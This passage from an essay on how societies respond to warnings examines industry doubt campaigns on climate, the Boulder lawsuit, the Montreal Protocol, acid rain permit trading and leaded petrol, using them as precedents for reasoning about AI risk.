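3. Use the press's habit of balance. Reporters often quote someone from each side of a dispute. If one side has a thousand scientists and the other has five, readers may get the impression of an even split. Maxwell and Jules Boykoff studied 636 articles about global warming in leading American newspapers from 1988 to 2002, and found that 53% gave roughly equal attention to human and natural causes.
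4. Lobby through third parties. The tobacco companies spent more than $600 million on the Tobacco Institute. Oil, coal and car companies formed the Global Climate Coalition in 1989, which questioned the science and opposed limits on emissions until it closed in 2002. ExxonMobil also gave money to think tanks such as the Cato Institute.

These methods reinforce one another. A company that funds a contrary study can give reporters a scientist to quote, and its lobbyists can show politicians the resulting articles as proof of a controversy.

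### How much do such messages change minds?

Sander van der Linden and colleagues (2017) asked 2,167 Americans what percentage of climate scientists had concluded that humans are causing climate change, showed them a message and asked again. Those who read that 97% of climate scientists agree raised their estimate by about 20 percentage points. Those who saw a petition rejecting the danger of climate change lowered theirs by about 9 points. The petition's organisers claim that more than 31,000 American scientists signed it, but few of the signatories are climate scientists.

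Psychologists often divide such changes by the typical spread of people's answers to compare experiments. By that measure, the accurate message had a very large effect (1.23) and the petition had a moderate effect in the opposite direction (−0.48). People who saw both hardly changed their estimate, so the petition cancelled out the accurate message, even though that message was much stronger on its own. A general warning that some groups try to mislead people about the science preserved about a third of the accurate message's effect, and a detailed explanation of the petition's flaws preserved about two thirds.

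John Cook and colleagues (2017) found that false balance, in this case an article that treated climate scientists and contrarians as equals, made readers think the scientists agreed less. The effect was larger among readers who strongly supported free markets.

But beliefs about what scientists think have only a modest influence on people's own beliefs. A 2022 review of 43 experiments by Aart van Stekelenburg and colleagues found that telling people about a scientific consensus raised their estimate of agreement by 0.55 on the same scale, but their own belief in the facts by only 0.12. If casting doubt on a consensus works in the same proportion, the petition would have shifted people's own beliefs by about 0.1, which is small. Real campaigns repeated their message for decades, so their effect may have been larger. The experiments also measured opinions only minutes after a single message,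 and they can't show whether a shift in opinion changes a law.

### The case that the campaigns caused the delay

In the United States, the timing fits well with the idea that the campaigns caused delay. In 1988, the year Hansen testified, George H. W. Bush promised as a presidential candidate to fight the greenhouse effect with the "White House effect". The campaign against climate science grew over the next few years. In 1997 about half of Republicans and about half of Democrats told Gallup that the effects of global warming had already begun. By 2008 about three quarters of Democrats thought so, but only about two fifths of Republicans. Congress rejected a broad energy tax in 1993 and failed to pass a limit on greenhouse gases in 2010.

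Kyle Meng and Ashwin Rode (2019) estimated how lobbying affected the second of these bills, which the House of Representatives had passed in 2009 by 219 votes to 212. They used companies' lobbying records and the way share prices moved as the bill's prospects changed. They concluded that lobbying by both sides combined lowered its chance of becoming law from 55% to 42%. That is a substantial effect on one important bill, but the estimate covers all lobbying, including by companies that accepted the science and lobbied because the bill would cost them money.

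The Senate voted unanimously against a treaty like Kyoto, but this is weaker evidence than it may seem that fossil fuel companies' campaigns caused the delay. Senators who accepted the science also worried about the cost and about other countries benefiting without cutting their own emissions.

### The case against

Governments were warned about climate change independently of Exxon. The American government received warnings in 1965 and 1979, before the fossil fuel companies' campaigns began, and did little in response to either.

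Countries with much weaker campaigns were often slow too. Later work by Maxwell Boykoff found little false balance in British newspapers. Japan had little organised denial, and its emissions did not peak until 2013, partly because it shut its nuclear plants after the Fukushima accident. These comparisons are imperfect, because companies also campaigned abroad. In 1997 Raymond told an oil conference in Beijing that waiting twenty years to act would make no significant difference to temperatures in the middle of the 21st century. Historians have found that French oil companies also encouraged doubt.

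Cheap substitutes did not exist either. A solar panel cost more than twenty times as much in 1990 as it does now, so limiting emissions then would have meant higher bills or fewer goods. If the campaigns delayed subsidies, though, they may also have delayed cheap solar power. And France already got about three quarters of its electricity from nuclear power by 1990, although its government had built the plants to reduce oil imports.

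The size of American emissions also limits how much the campaigns could have done directly. Suppose the campaigns alone had stopped the United States from halving its CO2 emissions between 1990 and 2025, roughly as Britain did. At 0.05°C of warming per 100 billion tonnes, the extra 65 billion tonnes or so have warmed the world by about 0.03°C. If the campaigns delayed the world's response by much, they must have done so indirectly, by leading the United States to weaken treaties, by giving other countries an excuse to wait, or by slowing the development of cheap clean energy. All three are plausible, since American opposition kept firm targets out of the 1992 convention, but nobody has measured these effects well.

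### Where scholars disagree

*Merchants of Doubt* (2010), by Oreskes and her fellow historian Erik Conway, makes the best-known case that the campaigns mattered. It traces how a small group of scientists, several with tobacco connections, disputed evidence on smoking, acid rain, ozone and the climate in turn. The journalist Nathaniel Rich argued in *Losing Earth* (2018) that the United States came close to acting on climate change in the 1980s, before the industry had organised against it, and failed mainly because people care little about the distant future. Many historians and climate writers objected that he had excused the industry and the officials in Bush's White House who opposed a treaty.

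Political scientists tend to focus more on who would lose money. Matto Mildenberger argues in *Carbon Captured* (2020) that polluters have had allies in both left-wing and right-wing parties, because unions in coal and heavy industry wanted to protect jobs while business wanted to protect profits. On this view, companies could block climate policy even if nobody doubted the science. Roger Pielke Jr. argues in *The Climate Fix* (2010) that most people already accepted that climate change was a problem but would not pay much to solve it.

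The evidence fits Mildenberger's account best for most countries, and manufactured doubt probably mattered most where a vote was close, as in Washington in 2009 and 2010. DuPont, the biggest maker of ozone-destroying chemicals, also questioned the science for years, but governments still agreed on a treaty. Doubt probably did more harm with tobacco, because each smoker had to decide whether to quit. A Philip Morris executive said the aim was to give smokers a "psychological crutch" to continue. Smoking among American adults still fell from 42% in 1965 to about a quarter by the late 1990s, so the campaign slowed the response but did not prevent it.

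### The climate lawsuits in 2026

American states, cities and counties have filed more than 30 climate lawsuits against fossil fuel companies (Woodruff, *Will Boulder's climate lawsuit proceed?*, 2026). In the most important current case, the city and county of Boulder, Colorado, sued ExxonMobil and the Canadian oil company Suncor in 2018, seeking money for damage from fires, floods and drought. Boulder's lawyer says the companies could keep producing as much fuel as they like and would only have to pay for having deceived people (Grist, *Supreme Court wrestles with who should pay for climate change*, 2026).

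Colorado's highest court allowed the case to proceed in May 2025, and the companies appealed to the US Supreme Court, which heard arguments on 5 October 2026. The companies, with the Trump administration's support, argued that a state cannot apply its own law to pollution from all over the world. The National Law Review's *Suncor v. Boulder County* (2026) notes that the justices may decide that the appeal came too early and leave that question open. Justice Samuel Alito, who owns shares in other oil companies, is not taking part, so a 4–4 tie is possible. A tie would let Boulder's case continue, according to CBS News' *Supreme Court wrestles with energy companies' bid to block major climate-change lawsuit*. A broad ruling for the companies could end most similar suits and threaten laws in Vermont and New York that make oil companies pay for climate damage, according to Aspen Public Radio's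 *Supreme Court hears Boulder climate case* (2026). The justices were not expected to rule for several months.

Justice Elena Kagan compared Boulder's suit with those that American states brought against tobacco companies in the 1990s. The oil companies' lawyer answered that smokers had suffered injury "quite directly". This difference will matter if a jury ever hears the case, because Boulder would have to show that deception led people to burn more fuel and that the extra fuel made its fires and floods worse. Historians and political scientists still dispute the first of these steps.

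The suits may eventually make companies more careful about contradicting their own scientists, but they are slow. Boulder's suit has gone eight years without reaching a jury, so a similar suit over AI could easily outlast a three-year takeoff.

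## Why did the world act early on the ozone layer?

Most ozone lies in the stratosphere, 15 to 30 kilometres up, where it absorbs much of the ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer and cataracts. In 1974 two chemists warned that a group of common industrial gases would destroy part of this layer. The makers of the gases disputed the science, but in 1987 governments signed a treaty to halve production, before anyone had proved that the gases had done any damage. Ozone is therefore the best example for people who think societies can use a warning.

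### From spray cans to a treaty

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) don't burn, aren't poisonous and react with almost nothing, so manufacturers put them in fridges, spray cans and insulating foam. Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, of the University of California, Irvine, worked out where the gases went afterwards. Nothing in the lower air breaks CFCs down, so they drift up into the stratosphere over several years, and ultraviolet light there splits off chlorine atoms. Each atom then goes through a cycle:

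1. It takes an oxygen atom from an ozone molecule, which leaves ordinary oxygen.
2. The resulting chlorine monoxide meets a loose oxygen atom. The two oxygen atoms pair up and the chlorine goes free.
3. The chlorine attacks another ozone molecule.

One chlorine atom can destroy about 100,000 ozone molecules before another reaction removes it. The most common CFCs also stay in the air for 50 to 100 years, so the damage would continue for decades after production stopped.

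Americans reacted quickly, cutting their demand for aerosol sprays by more than half, according to the legal scholar Cass Sunstein. The US government banned most CFC aerosols from 1978, and Canada, Sweden and Norway took similar steps. These bans were preventive, since nobody had yet measured any loss of ozone. They were cheap because pump sprays and other propellants already existed. Other uses of CFCs kept growing, and by the mid-1980s world CFC production was back to roughly its 1974 level.

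Meanwhile the scientific case seemed to weaken. The US National Academy of Sciences estimated in 1979 that continued emissions would eventually destroy about 16% of the ozone layer, but by 1984 its estimate was 2–4%. When governments adopted the Vienna Convention in March 1985, they promised to cooperate on research but did not agree to any cuts.

Two months later Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey reported that the ozone above their station each October had fallen by about 40% since the early 1970s. No model had predicted the fall. Scientists measure ozone in Dobson units, 100 of which would form a layer one millimetre thick at ground level (NOAA 2026). By that measure, the layer over the station had thinned from about three millimetres to less than two. A NASA satellite had recorded the same low values, but its software had flagged them as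 probable errors.

Governments signed the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987 and tightened it repeatedly.

| Agreement | What rich countries accepted |
|---|---|
| Vienna, 1985 | Research and exchange of information |
| Montreal, 1987 | Halving CFCs by the end of the 1990s; a freeze on halons, used in fire extinguishers |
| London, 1990 | Ending CFCs by 2000; a fund for poorer countries |
| Copenhagen, 1992 | Ending CFCs by 1996; limits on HCFCs, the first substitutes, which harm ozone less |
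| Kigali, 2016 | Cutting HFCs, later substitutes that spare the ozone layer but warm the climate |

### What nobody had proved in September 1987

When the treaty was signed, scientists had not detected a worldwide loss of ozone that they could distinguish from natural variation, or measured any general rise in ultraviolet light at ground level. They had seen the Antarctic hole but disagreed about whether it was caused by chlorine, changes in the winds or the solar cycle. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, recalls in *Ozone Diplomacy* (1991) that the delegates deliberately left the hole out of their discussions because nobody could explain it.

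An explanation for the hole came two weeks after the treaty was signed, when NASA announced the first results from a research plane that had flown into the hole from southern Chile during August and September. Its instruments showed ozone falling sharply where chlorine monoxide rose. According to the Ozone Secretariat, the UN office that serves the treaty, a ring of strong winds traps very cold air over Antarctica in winter, and clouds that form in this air amplify the destruction of ozone once sunlight returns. In March 1988 a panel of more than 100 scientists reported that ozone had also fallen over the populated parts of the northern hemisphere, by 1.7–3% since 1969.

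The treaty was partly a response to a forecast. It came thirteen years after Molina and Rowland's paper, and governments that would not accept any cuts in March 1985 accepted a 50% cut 30 months later. Benedick may be right that the ozone hole played no part in the formal talks, but it probably still mattered, because it kept ozone in the news and showed that the models could underestimate ozone loss. Other things also changed in those months, including the largest manufacturer's position.

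### The treaty's working parts

The original cuts were too small to protect the ozone layer, and the negotiators had expected to revise them. Members can decide at one of their meetings to speed up the cuts for any chemical already on the list. If they cannot agree unanimously, a qualified majority is enough. The new schedule binds every member about six months later without ratification. Adding a new chemical still requires an amendment that each country must ratify. Governments rarely agree to let others tighten their obligations by vote, but the members have always decided by consensus.

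Governments must also review the controls at least every four years, using reports from expert panels. One panel covers the science. Another, which includes many engineers from industry, advises on which uses of the chemicals have workable replacements. These reviews gave governments a regular chance to consider phasing out the chemicals faster.

The treaty restricted trade with countries that stayed out. Members may not buy CFCs from non-members or sell CFCs to them, and they agreed to stop importing products that contain CFCs, such as fridges. The penalty for staying out therefore grew with each country that joined. Taiwan could not join because it is not a UN member, but it followed the rules to protect its exports.

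The Montreal Protocol gave developing countries ten extra years to comply, but China and India still refused to join at first because rich countries had released most of the CFCs and the substitutes would cost more. In 1990 the members created the Multilateral Fund, which pays the extra cost of switching. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. UN agencies and the World Bank carry out most of the fund's projects, according to the World Meteorological Organization's *Expanding the Watch*. According to the Ozone Secretariat, the members agreed in November 2026 on $695 million for the next three years, including $335 million left over from earlier rounds.

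### When does it pay to act alone?

Free riding means benefiting from others' efforts against a shared danger without contributing. Suppose two countries, A and B, can each cut their emissions at a cost of 3, and each cut benefits both countries equally. The table shows what A ends up with if a cut is worth 2 to each country, and if it is worth 4.

| Who cuts | A's result if each cut is worth 2 | A's result if each cut is worth 4 |
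|---|---|---|
| Both | 2 + 2 − 3 = 1 | 4 + 4 − 3 = 5 |
| Only A | 2 − 3 = −1 | 4 − 3 = 1 |
| Only B | 2 | 4 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 |

In the middle column, A does better by not cutting, whatever B does. B is in the same position, so neither cuts and both get 0, although each would get 1 if both cut. In the last column, A gains by cutting even if B does nothing.

The US government's estimates put ozone clearly in the last column. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) calculated what the United States would gain from the 1987 Montreal Protocol and from making the same cuts alone. *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (Sunstein, 2007) compares these figures with estimates for the Kyoto Protocol. All the figures are in billions of dollars and cover only the United States.

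| | Benefit | Cost | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol | 3,575 | 21 | 3,554 |
| The same cuts by the United States alone | 1,373 | 21 | 1,352 |
| Kyoto Protocol | 12 | 325 | −313 |
| The Kyoto cuts by the United States alone | About 0 | 325 | −325 |

Most of the estimated benefit of protecting the ozone layer came from the value the EPA put on preventing more than five million American deaths from skin cancer by 2165. Estimates of such distant benefits depend heavily on their assumptions. But even if the EPA had overstated the benefit of the United States acting alone by a factor of sixty, the true benefit would still have covered the cost. Ronald Reagan's government disliked regulation, and some of its officials opposed a strong treaty, so the large gap between benefit and cost was useful to the treaty's supporters.

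The United States still needed other countries to act. The EPA projected that half of the ozone layer would be gone by 2100 without any controls, and that 49% would still be lost if only the United States acted, because production elsewhere would keep growing. Acting alone would have given Americans several decades with less ultraviolet light.

The Kyoto figures, which come from a model by the economists William Nordhaus and Joseph Boyer, are more disputable. Economists have since raised their estimates of the damage from warming. In 2023 the EPA estimated it at about $190 per tonne of CO2, several times its earlier figure. But most of that damage falls on other countries, so a government considering only its own citizens would still have a much weaker case for acting than it had with ozone. Kyoto would also have required the United States to cut its use of an essential fuel while setting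 no targets for China and India.

The economist Scott Barrett puts more weight on how the treaties were designed. In *Environment and Statecraft* (2003), he argues that Montreal changed countries' incentives, because its fund paid them to join and its trade limits made it costly to stay out. Under Kyoto, a country that missed its target was supposed to make up the shortfall plus 30% in the next period, but it could avoid this by leaving, as Canada did. Barrett doubts that countries could simply copy Montreal's trade limits for carbon, because making almost any product releases some CO2.

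Sunstein and Barrett explain different countries' behaviour, and both explanations are sound. American self-interest explains why the United States pushed for a treaty, while the fund and the trade limits better explain why China, India and Taiwan went along. The European Community, which had large producers of its own, resisted deep cuts until late in the talks. Each side had begun by proposing the kind of rule it already had at home. The Americans and their allies wanted a ban on CFC aerosols, and the Europeans wanted a cap on CFC production capacity.

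### Why did DuPont change sides?

DuPont made about a quarter of the world's CFCs. It called Molina and Rowland's work an unproven theory, but in a 1975 newspaper advertisement it promised to stop production if reputable evidence showed that CFCs endangered health by damaging the ozone layer. It looked for substitutes until about 1980 and then largely stopped, as the prospect of regulation faded. In September 1986 it announced its support for international limits.

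One explanation is that CFC makers stood to profit from a ban. CFCs were old products with thin margins, and any competent chemical company could make them. Substitutes were harder to make and would sell for several times the price, but customers would not buy them while CFCs were legal. James Maxwell and Forrest Briscoe make this case in *There's Money in the Air* (1997), and European officials suspected at the time that DuPont had a secret lead in developing substitutes. But DuPont had neglected its research for years and did not have a full range of substitutes ready in 1986. Edward Parson's history *Protecting the Ozone Layer* (2003) gives much less weight to the idea of a DuPont lead.

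The threat of American regulation better explains why DuPont supported international limits in 1986. A 1977 law required the EPA to regulate CFCs if it could reasonably expect them to endanger public health, and an environmental group had sued to make it do so. If DuPont was going to face limits at home, it would prefer its foreign competitors to face them too.

Neither motive explains the timing of DuPont's next step. In early 1988 three senators reminded the company of its promise. Its chief executive, Richard Heckert, replied on 4 March that the evidence did not call for dramatic cuts. On 15 March the scientific panel reported that ozone had fallen over the northern hemisphere, and on 24 March DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs altogether. The timing seems to have depended on the new evidence, though stopping was easier for a company that expected to sell the replacement.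 Tobacco companies had no comparable product to move to. DuPont's change also came after the American government had begun to press for a treaty, so governments can start to act before an industry agrees.

### What the treaty achieved

Countries have phased out 99.5% of ozone-depleting substances, according to the Ozone Secretariat. WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* reports that the amount of these substances in the Antarctic stratosphere has fallen about a third of the way from its peak around 2000 to its level before the ozone hole appeared. If countries keep their policies, ozone should return to its 1980 level around 2040 over most of the world, by 2045 over the Arctic and around 2066 over the Antarctic, according to the 2022 scientific assessment cited on the same page.

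The executive summary of the next assessment has been published, and the full report is due at the end of 2026, according to NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026). NASA scientists now expect the Antarctic ozone hole to recover by the 2070s (Cassella, *NASA Confirms*, 2026).

The size of the ozone hole in a single year is a poor guide to progress. The 2025 hole was among the five weakest since 1992, according to WMO (2026), the agency's yearly ozone bulletin, while the 2026 hole was the seventh largest in 48 years of monitoring. NOAA attributes the difference mainly to an unusually strong ring of winds around Antarctica. The 2026 hole had an average area of 25 million square kilometres, and it could have been up to 3.5 million larger if the air had contained as much chlorine as in 2000.

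An exemption in the treaty may slow the ozone layer's recovery. Members never limited the use of CFCs and similar chemicals as raw material for other products, because they assumed that this use would decline and that only 0.5% would leak. Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026) found that both assumptions were wrong. Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) reports that this use grew by 163% between 2000 and 2024 and that about 3.6% now escapes. At current rates, the leaks could delay recovery outside the polar regions by about seven years, to 2073. The official assessment gives a much earlier date, 2040, probably because Reimann and colleagues' study tracks when chlorine and bromine return to their 1980 levels. Ozone should recover sooner, partly because greenhouse gases cool the upper stratosphere, which slows ozone destruction.

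CFCs are also powerful greenhouse gases, so the treaty has slowed climate change almost by accident. Guus Velders and colleagues calculated in 2007 that by 2010 the treaty would prevent about five times as much warming pollution each year as Kyoto's targets required. Paul Young and colleagues estimated in *Nature* in 2021 that without the treaty the world would warm by an extra 2.5°C by 2100, partly because ultraviolet light would damage plants that absorb CO2. They assumed that CFC production would have grown by 3% a year throughout the century. As with the highest climate scenario, it is hard to believe that people would have let this happen, so the true figure is probably lower.

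The cuts in HFCs agreed at Kigali should prevent up to another 0.5°C of warming by 2100, according to WMO. The Ozone Secretariat says up to 1°C, but its figure includes the gains from more efficient cooling equipment.

### The CFC-11 that should not have been there

Countries had reported almost no production of CFC-11, once common in insulating foam, since 2006. In 2018 Stephen Montzka of NOAA and colleagues found that its concentration in the air was falling much more slowly than expected. Emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes a year, or a quarter, since 2012 because somebody was making it again.

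In 2019, Matthew Rigby and colleagues traced at least 40–60% of the global rise in CFC-11 emissions to eastern China, mainly the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. Instruments in South Korea and Japan had picked up bursts of the gas when the wind blew from eastern China, and the researchers used computer models of the winds to locate the source. The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, had already reported that Chinese foam makers admitted using CFC-11 because it was cheaper and worked well. Chinese officials inspected factories and closed illegal plants, and by 2019 emissions had fallen roughly to their level before the rise. The episode will delay the recovery of the ozone layer by a few years at most.

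The treaty had largely stopped a serious violation, but noticing it took about six years, and luck helped because two good monitoring stations happened to be downwind. Many regions have no such stations. At their November 2026 meeting, the members discussed building more but could not agree on terms for the countries that would host them. The Ozone Secretariat reports that they also failed to agree on new measures against illegal trade. Measured emissions of HFC-23, a very strong greenhouse gas, are higher than countries' reports can explain, and for now the members have asked for more analysis and voluntary data sharing.

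### Was ozone an easy case?

Many writers object that ozone depletion was too easy a problem to be a useful precedent. About two dozen companies made nearly all of the world's CFCs, which were a tiny part of the economy. The harm included cancer, which people fear, and would fall heavily on light-skinned voters in the countries that produced the gases. The United States could expect to gain even by acting alone. Fossil fuels have none of these advantages, except perhaps the concentration of producers.

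Replacing CFCs looked harder at the time than it does now. The American industry's lobbying group warned that equipment worth $135 billion depended on them. Electronics companies used one CFC to clean circuit boards and saw no adequate replacement, but within a few years many had switched to water or redesigned the process so that the boards needed no cleaning. In 1988 the EPA estimated that halving CFC use would cost about $3.55 per kilogram. By 1993 it expected a complete and faster phase-out to cost about $2.45 per kilogram. Engineers found cheap substitutes largely because the treaty made it certain that they would need them.

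So some of the ease came from the decision to act, and governments facing other dangers might get a similar benefit from early rules. But rules could not have created the rest, because no law can reduce the number of producers of a widely used fuel to two dozen, or make one country's cuts pay for themselves many times over at home. The ozone record is good evidence that governments will act on an unproven forecast when action is cheap and serves their own interests. It is much weaker evidence about dangers where governments have incentives not to act, and whether AI is such a danger is a separate question.

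### The score

Harry Slaper and colleagues (1996) projected skin cancer in the United States and north-western Europe under three scenarios. Without any limits, cases per person would quadruple by 2100. Under the original 1987 treaty they would double, which shows how optimistic the EPA had been. Under the stricter 1992 rules, the increase would peak at almost 10% around 2060 and then decline.

The 1992 rules avert about 97% of the extra cancers if we compare the worst point in each projection. The baseline may be too pessimistic, since people would probably have limited CFCs once cancers rose. If they had reacted late and stopped the increase only when cancers had doubled, the treaty would still have averted 90% of the extra cancers.

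| Entry | Ozone layer |
|---|---|
| Year of first credible warning | 1974 |
| Year of first binding measure | 1978 for national bans on aerosols; 1989 for the treaty in force |
| Share of the harm averted | 90% or more |
| Irreversible loss | Extra skin cancers, at most about 10% above the normal rate |
| Cost of acting | About $235 billion worldwide from 1987 to 2060, according to a 1997 study for the Canadian government |

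The remaining 10% is roughly the result of the years before 1987, when factories kept releasing gases that last for decades in the air. This case disproves the strong form of the pessimists' claim, since governments used most of a warning about a worldwide danger without first suffering a disaster at home. But the response took longer than a three-year takeoff would allow. Even counting only from the discovery of the hole, governments needed 28 months to sign the treaty and another 15 to bring it into force, and they had the previous decade's research to build on.

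## Were acid rain, leaded petrol and asteroid impacts warnings that were acted on?

Optimists cite three successes besides the ozone treaty. American power plants now emit 94% less sulphur dioxide, the main cause of acid rain, than in 1990. No country sells leaded petrol for cars any more, and astronomers have found nearly all the asteroids large enough to cause a global catastrophe. But the action on lead came half a century after the warning, and much of the benefit of the sulphur cuts was unplanned.

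### Acid rain: from dead fish to a treaty

Power plants that burn coal or oil release sulphur dioxide. In the air it turns into sulphuric acid, which rain and snow can bring down hundreds of kilometres away. Calcium in the soil neutralises the acid at first. When the calcium runs low, acid water carries aluminium out of the soil into lakes, where it kills fish.

In 1967 the Swedish soil scientist Svante Odén argued in a newspaper article that rain over Scandinavia was becoming more acidic and that much of the sulphur came from Britain and central Europe. He published the scientific version the next year. Lakes in southern Norway and Sweden were already losing their fish, so Odén was explaining damage that had begun, whereas Molina and Rowland forecast ozone loss before anyone had seen it. By 1977 an OECD monitoring project had confirmed that most of the sulphur falling on Norway and Sweden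 came from abroad.

Polluting countries had little reason to cut their emissions. Britain, for example, would have paid for any cut while Scandinavia got much of the benefit, because the wind over Britain blows mostly from the west. In 1979 more than thirty countries on both sides of the Iron Curtain signed the Convention on Long-Range Transboundary Air Pollution, which committed them to reduce pollution as far as possible but set no amounts or dates. West Germany had resisted anything stronger. It changed its position in 1982, after foresters reported that German trees were dying, and in 1983 it ordered large power plants to clean their smoke. In 1985, 21 countries signed the Helsinki Protocol and promised to cut sulphur by at least 30% from the 1980 level by 1993, but Britain, Poland and the United States refused to sign.

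The countries in the protocol cut their sulphur emissions by more than half by 1993. But in 2005 the political scientists Evan Ringquist and Tatiana Kostadinova found that the protocol itself had no measurable effect, after they accounted for countries already planning cuts being the most likely to join. The mass death of forests that Germans feared did not happen. Scientists still disagree about how far the sulphur cuts prevented it and how far foresters had exaggerated the danger.

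In 1980 the US Congress set up a ten-year study of acid rain, which cost more than $500 million, and Ronald Reagan's government cited the unfinished research as a reason to put off controls. George H. W. Bush promised to cut emissions in his 1988 campaign, and large majorities of both parties in Congress voted for the cuts in the Clean Air Act amendments of 1990. The study's final reports came too late to shape the law's main provisions.

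American policy had also made the problem worse. In the 1970s the government limited sulphur dioxide in the air around power plants. Power companies responded by building more than 400 tall chimneys, many of them over 150 metres high (Schmalensee and Stavins, 2012, *The SO2 Allowance Trading System*). The chimneys reduced pollution nearby, but the gas travelled farther and came down as acid elsewhere.

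### How the permit market worked

Pollution laws had usually required every plant to install the same equipment or meet the same limit. The 1990 law capped the whole industry's emissions, divided the total into permits to emit one ton each, and gave the permits to power plants for free. Owners can sell spare permits or save them for a later year, but must buy permits from others if their plants emit more than their own permits allow.

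Suppose plants A and B each emit 10,000 tons of sulphur dioxide a year, and the government wants to cut the total from 20,000 to 12,000. It gives each plant 6,000 one-ton permits. Plant A can switch to cleaner coal, which costs $100 per ton avoided. Plant B would need new equipment, which costs $500 per ton avoided. Permits sell for $300 each.

| | No trading: each plant cuts 4,000 tons | Trading: A cuts 8,000 tons and sells 4,000 permits to B |
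|---|---|---|
| A's result | Pays $0.4 million | Pays $0.8 million, receives $1.2 million, gains $0.4 million |
| B's result | Pays $2.0 million | Pays $1.2 million for permits |
| Cost of the cuts | $2.4 million | $0.8 million |
| Total emissions | 12,000 tons | 12,000 tons |

Trading lowers the cost by two thirds, and both owners are better off. Officials don't need to know which plant can cut emissions most cheaply, because each owner can compare the price of a permit with the plant's own costs.

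Emissions trading works only if plants cannot profit by cheating. Plants had to measure their emissions continuously and pay a fine of $2,000 for each ton without a permit, many times the usual price of a permit, and nearly all of them complied. The limits applied to the 263 dirtiest generating units from 1995 and to about 3,200 units from 2000, with a total cap of 8.95 million tons a year, half the 1980 level. Schmalensee and Stavins report that trading cost between 15% and 90% less than various kinds of conventional regulation would have.

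The programme also cost much less than expected. Official forecasts around 1990 were several billion dollars a year, and some industry forecasts were higher. Later estimates of the actual cost were $0.5–2 billion a year, roughly a quarter of the EPA's first forecast. But part of the saving came from cheaper rail freight, not the permits. Between 1976 and 1980 Congress had freed railways to set their own prices, and the cost of shipping low-sulphur coal from Wyoming and Montana to the Midwest then fell by more than half. About a third of the early cuts in emissions came from this cheaper coal, so only the other two thirds can be credited to the warning about acid rain.

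The law did not let the EPA lower the cap on emissions as the evidence changed, a weakness that the Montreal Protocol avoided. In 2005 George W. Bush's government tried to lower the cap by regulation, and the price of a permit rose above $1,200. A court struck the regulation down in 2008, and its replacement allowed little trade between states. In the EPA's 2012 auction a permit sold for 56 cents. Emissions kept falling after the market collapsed because rules on fine particles and mercury now limited them.

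### What the sulphur cuts achieved

Sulphur dioxide emissions from American power plants fell from 15.9 million tons in 1990 to 10.2 million in 2004. By 2021 the plants in the acid rain programme emitted 936,000 tons, according to EPA's *2021 Power Sector Programs* (2023). EPA's *Acid Rain Program Results* attributes the decline to the programme, later rules and a changing energy industry, in which cheap natural gas had replaced much of the coal.

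If emissions had stayed at their 1990 level, the plants would have released about 430 million tons from 1995 to 2021. Drawing straight lines between the published figures gives an estimate of about 200 million tons actually released, so the country avoided a little more than half.

Lakes and forests have recovered much more slowly. Soil that has lost calcium for decades takes decades to regain it, even under cleaner rain. Many lakes in the Adirondack mountains of New York are less acidic than they were in 1990, but some still cannot support fish. Norway still adds lime to its southern rivers to keep salmon alive. Acid badly damaged red spruce in the mountains of New England, but the trees have begun to grow faster again.

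Almost all the benefit of the US acid rain programme turned out to be better human health. Sulphur dioxide also forms tiny particles that cause heart and lung disease, and most of the evidence that they kill people came in the decade after 1990. The figures Schmalensee and Stavins collected put the programme's benefits at $59–116 billion a year, with more than 95% from better health and only about $0.5 billion from lakes and forests. Judged only by what Congress meant to protect, the law may not have been worth its cost, although one study found that it was.

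The response to acid rain was therefore a success, but there would have been a reasonable argument for delaying it. People could have asked Congress to wait for proof that cleaner lakes would be worth the cost, and if Congress had waited, many people would have died.

### Leaded petrol: a warning before the harm

In December 1921 researchers at General Motors found that a few grams of tetraethyl lead in a gallon of petrol stopped engine knock, the uneven burning of fuel that limits an engine's power. In October 1922, before the additive went on sale, the chemistry professor William Mansfield Clark wrote to the US Public Health Service that it was a serious menace to public health and that lead dust would probably collect along busy streets.

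*A 'gift of God'?* (Rosner and Markowitz, 1985) describes how officials responded to the letter. An assistant surgeon general wanted experiments, but the head of the relevant division objected that they might take a year and preferred to rely on industry for data. When the Surgeon General asked the manufacturers about the danger, Thomas Midgley of General Motors replied that nobody had done any experiments, though he was confident that the average street would be practically free of lead. Leaded petrol went on sale in February 1923.

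General Motors then paid the federal Bureau of Mines to test exhaust fumes on animals. By 1924 the Bureau's contract gave the Ethyl Corporation, which sold the additive, the right to approve any publication. That October, at a Standard Oil plant in New Jersey that made tetraethyl lead, five of the 49 workers died within days, and 35 more suffered tremors, hallucinations or other severe symptoms. New York City, Philadelphia and several states banned leaded petrol. The Bureau released its reassuring results the day after the fifth death. Alice Hamilton, the country's leading authority on industrial poisons, was among the Harvard experts who criticised the study.

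According to Kovarik (2005), in *ETHYL*, the companies falsely argued that they had no alternative to lead. Their own researchers had found several other additives that worked, including alcohol. But lead was cheap, at about a cent per gallon, and Midgley had calculated in 1923 that it could earn $36 million a year.

### Kehoe's rule

In April 1925 the Yale physiologist Yandell Henderson warned that lead poisoning would develop so gradually that nearly everyone would be using leaded petrol before the public and the government noticed (quoted in Mielke, 2018, *Dynamic Geochemistry of Tetraethyl Lead Dust during the 20th Century*). The Surgeon General held a conference on the safety of leaded petrol in May, and the companies suspended sales while they waited for the result.

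Robert Kehoe, a young doctor whom General Motors had hired the year before, told the conference that the companies would stop selling leaded petrol at once if anyone could show an actual danger to the public. Until then, he said, nobody should give up such a useful product on the basis of opinion. Nriagu (1998), in *Clair Patterson and Robert Kehoe's Paradigm of "Show Me the Data"*, argues that this demand for proof delayed controls for nearly forty years.

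Kehoe's rule works only if somebody independent is looking for the danger. The people who had to prove harm had no funds for research, and the lead industry, which did, had no wish to find harm. The industry built Kehoe's laboratory in Cincinnati, financed most of his research and paid his whole salary except for one dollar a year from the university. He was also the Ethyl Corporation's medical director. As late as 1966, he told the US Senate that most research on lead in the general population had come from his laboratory, with the industry's money.

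A doctor at the conference proposed the opposite rule, that the companies should withhold leaded petrol until somebody had proved it safe. The lead industry's defenders later pointed out that this rule was flawed too, because nobody can prove that a substance never does any harm. Applying it strictly would block almost any new product.

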